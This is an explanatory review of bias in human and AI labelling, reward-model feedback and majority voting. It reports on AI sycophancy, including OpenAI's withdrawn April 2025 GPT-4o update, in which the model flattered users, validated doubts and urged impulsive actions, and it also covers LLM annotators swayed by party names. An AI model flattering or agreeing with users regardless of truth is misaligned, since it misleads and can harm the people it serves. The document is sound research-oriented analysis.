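Critics doubt that motives matter much in more ordinary conditions. In earlier experiments, researchers gave people partly informative news and tested whether they reacted more strongly to good news than to bad. Thaler cites three papers that found this effect and five that did not. The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in 2019 that people believe partisan fake news more because they don't think hard enough than because they want it to be true. Thaler accepts that such explanations may hold when messages carry real evidence,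 as they do in most labelling tasks. Thaler's participants may also have already believed that fake news usually attacks their own side. That prior belief, rather than a motive, could explain the political results, but it is unlikely to explain the results about personal performance.

The usual accuracy bonuses give people almost no incentive to correct a bias this small. Under a Brier-based rule with a $5 bonus, an error of 4.5 percentage points would cost someone only about one cent, and they wouldn't know they were making it. Bonuses should help more if Pennycook and Rand are right, because paying for correct answers rewards thinking harder.

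### Politics in crowd fact-checking

Some developers train misinformation detectors on labels from crowd workers, whose politics could affect what they accept as true. Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020), in *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, had about 600 American workers rate 180 statements, 120 by American politicians and 60 by Australian ones, with equal numbers from each country's two main parties. Professional fact-checkers had already rated all the statements. Workers had to find a web page to support each rating, using a search engine that left out the fact-checkers' own sites. To measure how well each worker told truth from falsehood, the team subtracted the worker's standardised rating of false statements from that of true ones.

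Liberals averaged 0.25 on this measure and conservatives −0.21. The groups overlapped heavily, with standard deviations of about 1.5 and 1.3, so a randomly chosen liberal would have outscored a randomly chosen conservative only about 59% of the time. Workers who opposed a wall on the southern US border averaged 0.17, and those who supported it −0.38. Neither workers' party identification nor their views on climate regulation made a significant difference.

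These gaps don't show why some groups were less accurate. Workers who did better on a short test of reflective thinking were slightly better at telling true from false (a correlation of 0.15), which weakly supports the view that lack of thought is the problem. Motivated reasoning should produce a more specific pattern, with each side overrating its own politicians and underrating the other side's.

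*The Effects of Crowd Worker Biases in Fact-Checking Tasks* (Draws, La Barbera and colleagues, 2022) examined whether workers favour statements that match their politics. In an existing dataset, the researchers noticed a slight tendency for workers, especially Republicans, to overrate such statements. Because workers were too generous to statements in general, the average worker judged other parties' statements more accurately than those of their own party. The researchers then preregistered their hypotheses and collected 2,200 new judgements, in which they found no significant sign that workers favoured their own party. But each worker rated only six statements by American politicians, so the test could have missed a small effect.

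Workers tended to overrate the truth of statements by politicians they liked and underrate statements by politicians they disliked. The correlation between liking and error was 0.25, so liking accounted for about 6% of the variation in errors. Even this effect may come from prior beliefs rather than motivated reasoning. People may like politicians they have found honest, and it is reasonable to give an honest person's statement more credit before checking it.

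Draws and colleagues advise developers to hide speakers' names where the task doesn't need them, although they didn't test this. Hiding names should help whether the effect of liking a speaker comes from a motive or a prior belief, because workers would have no named speaker to like or dislike. Neither hiding names nor averaging more workers would fix the general tendency to rate statements as truer than they are, which averaged 0.33 on a scale from −1 ("false") to 1 ("true"). Giving more weight to confident workers could make things worse, since the workers most confident in their fact-checking tended to be the least accurate.

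### Party names in political texts

Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, tested how annotators label political statements with and without a party name. They took 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos and replaced each original party name at random with one of four party names or no name. Ten coders then labelled each statement as positive, negative or neutral/unclear. A coder might see "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" attributed to the Greens, the Social Democrats, the centre-right People's Party, the radical-right Freedom Party or no party. Because the names were assigned at random, the wording of the statements can't explain any difference in labels between the parties.

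*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) reproduced the results from the original data. Attributing a statement to the Greens made a positive label 22 percentage points more likely than naming no party, mostly in place of "neutral". Attributing it to the Freedom Party cut the odds of a more favourable label by about 60%. Naming either of the two centre parties had no detectable effect.

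Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer's results look more like the effect of prior beliefs than of motivated reasoning. The coders knew where the Greens and the Freedom Party stood on immigration, and they seem to have fallen back on that knowledge when a statement was ambiguous. Using a party's reputation is sensible if the label is supposed to record what the party meant, but it is an error if the label is supposed to record what the text says. It also makes the research circular when political scientists use the labels to find out where parties stand. Extra coders wouldn't help, since they would know the same reputations and make the same inference. Developers therefore have to decide what a label should record before they decide whether to hide the source.

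Replacing the coders with a language model did not remove the bias in 2024. Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave the same statements to two OpenAI models and two of Meta's Llama models. In a comparable analysis, the Greens' name made a positive label about 46 percentage points more likely, and the names of the centre parties also affected the models' labels.

### Experts and the side that hires them

Courts offer a cleaner way to study motives, because opposing sides often hire their own experts to assess the same person. Records of real cases show experts leaning towards the side that hired them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* explains that these records can't show why, because lawyers may pick experts who already lean their way.

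Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, assigned experts to a side themselves, so lawyers could not pick experts who already leaned their way. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score sex offenders' files on two standard risk instruments. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts first attended free training on both instruments. Three weeks later, a lawyer met each of them for about 15 minutes, posing as a prosecutor to half and as a defence lawyer to the rest. All the experts then scored the same three main files, and only four guessed that the case was invented.

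On the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, and in 29% of pairs the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher. Normal variation would produce a gap that large less than 3% of the time. The largest average difference across all the comparisons was 0.85 standard deviations, which means the prosecution expert would give the higher score in about 73% of pairs.

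The bias was weaker on the other instrument, the Static-99. Palo Alto University's *What should forensic psychologists know about PCL-R training for field reliability challenges* attributes this to the Static-99's tighter structure, which leaves less to subjective judgement. Experience and specialty made no difference. When the researchers asked who was most prone to this bias, the experts generally named people unlike themselves. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones.

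The two groups differed only by chance before they met the lawyer, so different prior beliefs are unlikely to explain the lean in their scores. However, the lawyer also gave each group a talk suited to its side, which may have persuaded some experts as well as winning their loyalty. Money alone can't have produced the lean, because the fee didn't depend on the scores.

Annotators who compare a company's chatbot with a rival's might similarly favour the company that is paying if they know which one it is. The experiments didn't test this, but hiding which company's model wrote each answer is easy. More specific scoring instructions should also help, if the difference between the two instruments carries over to labelling.

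Asking experts to consider both sides has achieved less. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, tested a method in which people weigh the evidence against rival explanations. Participants working for the defence emphasised evidence that undermined a witness's statement more than participants working for the prosecuting side did, and the method did not significantly change this. The two groups' overall ratings of the witness's credibility didn't differ significantly to begin with, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the method could correct biased ratings. *Allegiance bias in statement reliability evaluations* tested a simpler instruction, which told students acting as expert witnesses to consider arguments for and against the hypothesis, but it did not eliminate the bias.

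### Answers that save effort

Annotators can also have a motive unrelated to the subject. Many crowd workers earn a fixed fee per task, so they earn more per hour if they finish sooner. Roitero and colleagues paid $1.50 per task, aiming for at least the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. That allows about 12 minutes for a questionnaire and 11 statements, each requiring a supporting web page. Someone who finished in six minutes would earn $15 an hour.

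When annotators try to save effort, the harm to the labels depends on which answers are quickest to give. Suppose annotators mark comments as "offensive" or "fine" and have to write a reason only when they choose "offensive". A tired annotator may choose "fine" while knowing that the comment is offensive. This is misreporting rather than motivated reasoning, because the annotator's own belief doesn't change. If everyone avoids writing a reason for the same borderline comments, a majority vote won't correct those labels.

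Researchers have little direct evidence on how often annotators do this. In an existing dataset that Draws and colleagues explored, the more biased groups of workers also tended to work faster. This is consistent with workers saving effort, but quick workers may also differ from slow ones in ability or confidence. Standard quality checks catch only the crudest cases. Roitero and colleagues required workers to spend at least two seconds on each statement and to rate an obviously true statement higher than an obviously false one. Someone answering at random would pass the second check a third of the time on their three-level scale and about half the time on their 100-level scale.

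The simplest remedy is to make every answer take the same effort, for example by asking for a reason whichever label the annotator chooses. Accuracy bonuses are also more likely to work here than against motivated reasoning, because an annotator who knows the right answer but withholds it to save time can change their behaviour once the bonus is worth more than the time. Neither fact-checking team paid for correct answers, so their data can't show how large the bonus would have to be.

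### Two opposing AI advisers

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested presenting people with the other side's arguments, rather than telling them to think of those arguments themselves. The subject was COVID-19, on which many people hold strong prior beliefs. From 650 candidates, they selected 68 American judges, 34 with mainstream views of the pandemic and 34 with sceptical views. The judges had to decide whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The 121 claims came from a dataset in which experts had checked each claim against scientific papers.

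The judges first gave an answer and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. In the debate condition, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question both. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single copy argued for a randomly chosen answer, which was wrong about half the time. The models had reference sources to cite in both conditions. A session took about 11 minutes and ended with the judge giving a final answer and confidence rating.

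The researchers kept 448 sessions of each kind. The last two rows of this table split the single-adviser sessions by whether the adviser happened to be arguing for the correct answer:

| Sessions | Number | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposing advisers | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| One adviser, all sessions | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| One adviser, arguing for the correct answer | 218 | 61.9% | 83.9% |
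| One adviser, arguing for the wrong answer | 230 | 60.9% | 37.4% |

The single adviser seems to have had almost no overall effect only because its good and bad influence cancelled out. Judges did far better with a correct single adviser than with a debate, and far worse with a wrong one. If judges reacted the same way to a more reliable adviser, that adviser would have to be right about 70% of the time to match the debate. A debate between two opposing advisers is therefore most useful when nobody knows how reliable a single adviser is.

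The judges' stated confidence was also more accurate after debates than after advice from a single adviser, with Brier scores of 0.231 and 0.335 respectively (lower is better). Answering "50%" every time would score 0.25, so the judges did only slightly better than that after a debate and worse after a single adviser. They were overconfident in both conditions, most of all when they claimed more than 80% confidence.

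Debate raised the accuracy of judges with mainstream views from 64.2% to 71.1%, and that of sceptics from 62.0% to 69.0%. A single adviser lowered the mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to about 56% but raised the sceptics' from 59.3% to 64.3%. Accuracy was therefore higher with debate than with a single adviser, by 15.2 percentage points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics. The 4.7-point advantage was not statistically significant. Nor was the difference between the two advantages, in a model that allowed for each judge's repeated answers (p = 0.13), so it would be premature to conclude that debate helps one group more.

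When a single adviser disagreed with judges in Rahman and colleagues' study, the judges switched to its answer in about 60% of sessions. A wrong adviser talked about 60% of mainstream judges who had started with the correct answer out of it, compared with 39% of sceptics. These figures point to persuasion as a bigger problem than resistance, since people determined to protect their beliefs would have given way less often. Rahman and colleagues, however, suggest that judges often resisted an adviser who disagreed with them.

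The experiment can't separate motive from prior belief as Thaler's did, because the arguments contained real evidence and the judges may have had honest reasons to trust or doubt them. It also can't show how much of the benefit came from the exchange between the advisers, because a debate always includes someone arguing for the correct answer, whereas only half of the single-adviser sessions did. Showing judges two written summaries, one for each side, might have worked just as well.

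Strong beliefs remained hard to correct. Among judges who started out wrong and at least 70% confident, a third switched to the correct answer after a debate and 42% did so with a single adviser, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Debate more clearly helped confident judges who started out right, as 13% abandoned the correct answer after a debate, compared with 27% with a single adviser.

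The researchers then replaced the human judges with GPT-4o, giving it personas based on the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of the people in the study. After debates in which the advisers knew these details, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time with a persona, compared with 69.8% without one. But the personas didn't make it a better substitute for the human judges, since after debates it agreed with the corresponding judge 66% of the time with a persona and 68% without one.

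## Biases that many annotators share when they rate AI answers

Annotators who compare chatbot answers tend to favour the one that is longer, better formatted or more confident, and sometimes the one that agrees with the user. These biases push most annotators in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel out the way some partisan errors do when a group includes both sides.

### Judging by what is easy to see

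Annotators can see at a glance that an answer is long and well organised, but checking whether it is true may take an hour of research. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how much each kind of fault affects people's ratings. One group of crowd workers scored 900 texts, most of them written by language models, from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. A second group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misstatements of material the user had supplied lowered it much less.

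Annotators' general impression of an answer also affected how they judged its accuracy. The researchers mixed in some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. These deserved low marks for relevance, but annotators also marked them down on factual accuracy, even though there was no reason to expect more false statements in them.

A made-up case shows how a shared preference for longer answers can make majority votes less accurate. Two answers contradict each other, and a fifth of annotators check the facts and always pick the right one. The rest don't check, and pick the longer answer 70% of the time. If the longer answer is right, each annotator has a 76% chance of choosing it, and taking the majority of nine raises that to 96%. If the shorter answer is right, each annotator has only a 44% chance of choosing it, and taking the majority of nine lowers that to 36%, so adding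 annotators makes the result worse.

Surface features are sometimes informative. AISI points out that people can judge how much to trust an expert from the tone, confidence or crispness of a message, even outside their own field, but it leaves open whether AI answers carry similar signals.

### Length and formatting

In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), users of the company's chat application compared answers from pairs of unnamed models, including GPT-5 Chat and Claude Opus 4.1. An answer that was 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20% of the time, with some comparisons ending in ties. Users also preferred answers with richer formatting and answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users associate a longer wait with more thorough work.

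Longer answers often contain more content, so these win rates don't show that people like length for its own sake. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, came closer to isolating the effect of length. They had a language model rewrite answers to add padding, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness while changing as little else as possible. Three annotators then judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the added features made people slightly less likely to choose an answer (correlation of −0.12), but people usually chose the version with a list. In a sample of ordinary training comparisons where only one answer had a list, annotators chose the answer with the list 65.5% of the time.

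Annotators may therefore prefer longer answers largely because they contain more content. But *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that people were also more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer. Participants read a model's answer to an exam or trivia question and estimated the chance that it was right. Some saw a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some a short one, and some only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

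Long explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 0.50 for guessing. It was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure, so the models had useful information that their explanations did not convey. All three models are old now, and a stronger model might give explanations that are easier to check. Still, most participants knew little about the exam subjects, and many annotators also know little about the subjects they rate.

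### Confident tone

Hosking and colleagues also tested the effect of tone. They gave models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowd workers marked the factual errors, and the three researchers carefully checked a subset. Excluding refusals, the crowd workers found factual errors in 7.1% of the cautious answers and 2.2% of the authoritative ones, while the researchers found them in 12.5% and 24.6%. The crowd workers therefore judged the authoritative answers more accurate, although the researchers found errors in them about twice as often.

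The researchers based their rates on roughly 60 answers per style and knew what they were testing, so the exact figures are uncertain. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors. Neither point explains why the crowd's estimates moved in the opposite direction.

In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, readers were less confident in answers when the explanations began "I am not sure". When the team analysed only the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Tone could therefore be a good guide to accuracy if models used confident wording only when it was justified.

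A positive tone sways annotators less than length does. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare two anonymous models. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But in an analysis that included length and formatting, the coefficient for a very positive tone was only 0.03, against 0.24 for length.

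### Agreement with the user

AI researchers call excessive agreement with the user sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study, examined 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train its models. The team used GPT-4 to describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though annotators also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

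The team also gave crowd workers a harder test, on 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five workers chose between an answer that corrected the user and a persuasive one that agreed with the misconception. The workers couldn't look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise.

These results don't separate sycophancy from proper agreement, since a chatbot should agree with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, made that distinction in three sets of human comparisons. HH-RLHF is the Anthropic data, for which crowd workers chose the more helpful answer. The other two are votes from Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, a newer collection designed to capture the values of annotators in five countries. A language model graded how strongly each answer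 agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

| Claims by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
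| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. The bottom row is more worrying because Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user's moral claim was invalid, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured disagreement.

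One possible reason is that Chatbot Arena voters judge replies to their own messages. The crowd workers in the misconception test judged replies to someone else, as did the annotators in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, who chose flattering rewrites only about half the time. Such tests may therefore understate how much people like being agreed with. But the three datasets also differ in their prompts, models and annotators, so comparing them can't show whether this is the reason.

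### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed memory and the freshness of the training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI didn't report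 how much of the shift came from the feedback alone.

OpenAI's tests missed the new model's sycophancy. Its automated evaluations of behaviour generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't explicitly on their list of things to check. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, but later said this was the wrong decision.

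The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault. Its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that the update had added to training, so a model that had learned to win approval would also do well in the trial. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely but would not have shown whether the approval was deserved. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when user trials look good.

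### Biases built into the task

The way developers set up a task can bias annotators too. For example, Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, introduced a format that turned some ordinary chats into comparisons. In May 2026, its *Leaderboard Changelog* reported that voters in this format favoured the answer on the left, as well as models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies in the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to its ranking formula.

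Developers can deal with left-right bias more directly by randomising which answer appears on the left. Each model then benefits about as often as it suffers, and the bias becomes random error. Developers need to vary the order between annotators as well as between items, because if nine people all see the same answer on the left, a majority vote keeps the bias.

*compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website for comparing chatbots, lists the disproportionate effect of an answer's opening on preferences as a known bias. It adds that some voters may not read both answers carefully.

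Instructions change what annotators pay attention to. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, workers' overall scores tracked specific errors more closely if they had just checked the answer for those errors. Workers who hadn't done this check were told to imagine being the user and consider how happy they would be with the answer, which leaves a lot to personal taste. Worked examples can also shift judgements, much as the proportion of cancerous cells in the feedback changed people's answers in the blood-cell experiments.

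There is less direct evidence on fatigue. Fatigue is unlikely to explain the preference for long answers on Scale AI's platform, where users who had made fewer than 20 comparisons accounted for 95% of the total. It may be a bigger problem for people who audit AI systems for rare failures. AISI expects these auditors to struggle to stay attentive when nearly everything they see is fine.

### Correcting for style

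Public rankings of chatbots now often use a statistical correction. The standard ranking model gives each chatbot a strength β, and Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added a term for style:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γz)

Here σ is the same logistic function that reward models use, z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how much voters care about that difference. For length, z is the difference in tokens divided by the total for both answers, so 20 extra tokens matter a lot when the answers are short and hardly at all when they are long. If two chatbots are equally strong but one writes longer answers, and γz is 0.25 in its favour, it will win 56% of the time. Without the γz term, that advantage would inflate the chatbot's estimated strength.

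When Li and colleagues corrected for length and formatting, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. Length mattered far more than headings, lists or bold type. In Scale AI's 2025 ranking, controlling for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first.

Both groups warn that the method relies on observed votes rather than an experiment. If a model writes longer answers because it has more to say, the formula may count part of its quality as style. The correction also applies only to a model's average score, not to individual votes, so a developer who trains a model on those votes still trains it on biased data.

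Another remedy is to ask about correctness separately. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Rating each quality separately, instead of giving a single score, made AI judges noticeably better at assessing factual accuracy but didn't significantly improve crowd workers' ratings. A separate question doesn't help much if people answer it from the same overall impression, which fits the finding that annotators marked irrelevant answers as less factual.

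Annotators also need a way to find the correct answer and enough time to use it. Hosking and colleagues told workers to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, but they missed most of the errors in authoritative answers. Pay may be part of the reason. Workers received £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median earnings were over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to read a prompt and two answers, and check each answer for seven kinds of error. AISI still lists it as an open question whether giving raters more time to reflect improves training, since more time per label also means fewer labels.

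### When style is what people want

Some style preferences are reasonable, since a numbered list, for example, can make a recipe easier to follow. Chen and colleagues found that very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them for fun. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) describes an automated chatbot test whose makers originally randomised the order of answers but left length and style alone, because people showed similar biases.

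The objection that these biases are real preferences is strongest for formatting. People chose lists even when the rest of the answer stayed much the same, and they are good judges of what they find easy to read. The objection is much weaker for a confident tone, which led annotators to believe false things. Someone who prefers a confident answer because it seems more accurate would presumably change their mind on learning that it was wrong. Developers could test this by showing annotators the correct answer after they choose and asking them to choose again. If they make the same choice, it is more likely to reflect a real preference.

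Removing a style preference indiscriminately can make a reward model worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) tests two methods of making reward models less sensitive to length. Both worked, but the models then predicted people's choices less accurately overall, and their failure rate more than doubled on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

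## When adding annotators helps and when it hurts

A majority vote is the most common way to combine several labels into one. Whether it improves on a single label depends on how often annotators are right about each item and whether they tend to be wrong on the same items.

### Majority votes among independent annotators

Suppose three annotators choose between two labels without influencing each other, and each is right with probability p. All three are right with probability p³. Exactly two can be right in three ways, depending on who is wrong, and each way has probability p²(1 − p). The majority is therefore right with probability

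p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three annotators independently choose between two labels and each is right with probability p, their majority vote is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). This is 0.784 when p is 0.7 and 0.352 when p is 0.4. The change in accuracy from using three annotators instead of one is p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. The gain is largest, at almost 10 percentage points, when each annotator is right about 79% of the time. At 99% it is only about one point, because there are few errors left to correct.

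The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result in 1785. His theorem applies to questions with two possible answers, when each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and the voters' errors are independent. Under these conditions, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows. For example, if nine annotators are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 90% of the time.

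If each annotator is usually wrong, larger groups do worse. This is why extra votes raised the number of missed blasts in the blood-cell experiments that Epping and colleagues reanalysed. With more than two labels, a large group will still do well even if each annotator is right less than half the time, as long as the correct label is the most common choice.

### When annotators are wrong together

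Annotators' errors are seldom independent, because they read the same confusing items and often follow the same guidelines. The error correlation, ρ, is 0 if one annotator's errors are unrelated to another's, and 1 if both are wrong on exactly the same items. If n annotators each have error variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

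*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies this formula to votes, for which σ² is p(1 − p). With independent annotators the variance would be σ² / n. Comparing the two gives the effective number of annotators, which is how many independent people would produce an equally steady average:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, five annotators count as about 2.3 independent annotators, and ten count as about 2.7. Adding more can never raise this number above 1/ρ, or about 3.3.

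Reducing the correlation can therefore achieve more than adding people. If ρ fell to 0.15, five annotators would count as 3.1, nearly as many as an unlimited number at 0.3. Developers could try to lower ρ by recruiting people with different backgrounds. Training everyone the same way may raise it. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, taught medical novices to diagnose lung cancer from scans. AI help during training made individuals more accurate, but it led to more shared errors than AI help during the diagnoses themselves, and these shared errors limited the benefit of combining their judgements.

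A bias that everyone has on every item is a separate problem. If all annotators add b points to every score, the average squared error of their combined score is

b² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / n

Only the last term contains n, so adding annotators leaves the first two unchanged. Measuring ρ won't reveal b, because a correlation only reflects how errors vary around their average. Annotators who all score every answer one point too high can still have an error correlation of zero.

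The effective number has another limitation, which is that it can't show whether a large majority will be right. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a group grows, its error rate approaches the share of situations in which each member is more likely to be wrong than right. In labelling, the situation can be the item itself. The table compares three invented crowds whose members are all right 70% of the time on average:

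| | Right 70% of the time on every item | Right 80% of the time on most items, 30% on a fifth | Always right on a third of items, right 55% of the time on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correlation | 0 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Majority of 3 | 78% | 76% | 72% |
| Majority of 9 | 90% | 80% | 75% |
| Majority of 101 | over 99.9% | 80% | 90% |
| Limit | 100% | 80% | 100% |

The third crowd has a slightly higher error correlation than the second, yet its majority eventually gets everything right as annotators are added, because most people would label each of its items correctly. The second crowd's majority stops improving at 80% accuracy. On the items that most people would get wrong, a vote of 101 people would typically come out about 71 to 30 for the wrong label, which a developer who saw only the votes would take for a clear result.

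### How much groups gain in practice

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) checked a crowd's majority labels against an expert's. Six German-speaking crowd workers labelled comments from German political parties' TikTok accounts as hostile to immigrants or not. An independent expert then relabelled 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's labels.

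The expert agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3% of the comments. Agreement was 96.3% on the 81 comments where the crowd was unanimous and 71.8% on the 39 where it split. Split votes were therefore a good guide to where the expert was needed. If the team had sent the expert only those 39 comments, it would have found 11 of the 14 disagreements.

Voting itself added less than four points to agreement with the expert, who agreed on average with 84.6% of the individual workers who had labelled a comment. The majority of three independent workers with that level of agreement would have matched the expert about 94% of the time. With only 120 comments, the true figure for the majority could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 93%, but even the top of that range is slightly below the figure for independent workers.

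Hakimi and colleagues justify majority voting by noting that the expert agreed with individual workers more than the workers agreed with each other (average kappas of 0.65 and 0.47). The comparison is weaker than it looks because the expert's sample had a larger share of hostile comments than the full set, and kappa depends on the mix of labels. The team also didn't select workers by political orientation. If the expert and the workers had similar politics, they could agree on labels that people with other views would reject.

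Groups of AI judges have gained even less. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested how well small language models judge whether another model's answer is correct. They formed all ten possible three-member juries from their five best judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more often than its best member. Seven of the ten juries did worse than that single judge. Three judges of similar accuracy with independent errors would have reached about 97%.

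Laddha and colleagues attribute this to shared errors, although they don't report a correlation. Their results on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fit that explanation, since all five judges scored between 79.4% and 79.7%. But errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern. If the program that sets the correct verdicts wrongly rejects an answer, every judge that correctly accepts it is marked wrong, and combining their verdicts can't fix that. Laddha and colleagues acknowledge that their program may misclassify a small fraction of answers.

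*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine models from seven developers. The models labelled 1,000 language-inference items, and Kohli treated the majority label of 100 human annotators as correct. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority label was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% in a simulation of independent judges. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

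Some of these errors may be reasonable readings. Many of the items divided the human annotators, so if all nine models chose a reading that 40 of the 100 people shared, Kohli would count nine errors. Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed to allow for difficulty, and this explained only 7% of the shortfall. But the check doesn't cover cases where the models all favour the same minority reading.

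*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) provides a clearer case, using multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Comparing a panel with its best member is a demanding test, because a developer has to know which member is best. Kohli's panel did beat its members' average accuracy of 67.5%. A majority vote is therefore reasonable when nobody knows who the best annotator is. If a developer has enough gold-standard items to find out, relying on that annotator, or giving better annotators more weight, may work better.

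Human annotators' errors may be less correlated than those of language models, which learn from much of the same text, but a unanimous human label still needs checking. *JABER* (2026) describes a quality-control method for groups of human and AI judges. The method treats agreement as a sign of either a correct label or a shared bias, and updates the probability of each as new judgements arrive.

### More labels per item or more items for training

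A developer who can afford 3,000 labels could label 3,000 comments once or 1,000 comments three times. If annotators are independently right 70% of the time, 30% of the single labels will be wrong, compared with 21.6% of the majority labels. The larger set is still usually better for training, because training on many similar comments averages out random errors in their labels.

A rough rule from learning theory is that N two-category labels with random errors are worth about N(2p − 1)² perfect ones, where p is the probability that a label is correct. The factor 2p − 1 is 1 for a perfect annotator and 0 for one who guesses. By this rule, the 3,000 single labels are worth 480 perfect ones and the 1,000 majority labels about 320.

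The calculation assumes that new items are free. If each item is a medical scan that a hospital has to supply, asking more people about the same scan may be cheaper than finding another. The calculation also assumes that errors are random, but when only one person labels an item, that person's standards can have a large effect. In the main round of the hate-speech study, the strictest worker marked 37% of comments as hostile, while the others marked between 16% and 29%. This worker applied a stricter standard to every training comment they labelled alone.

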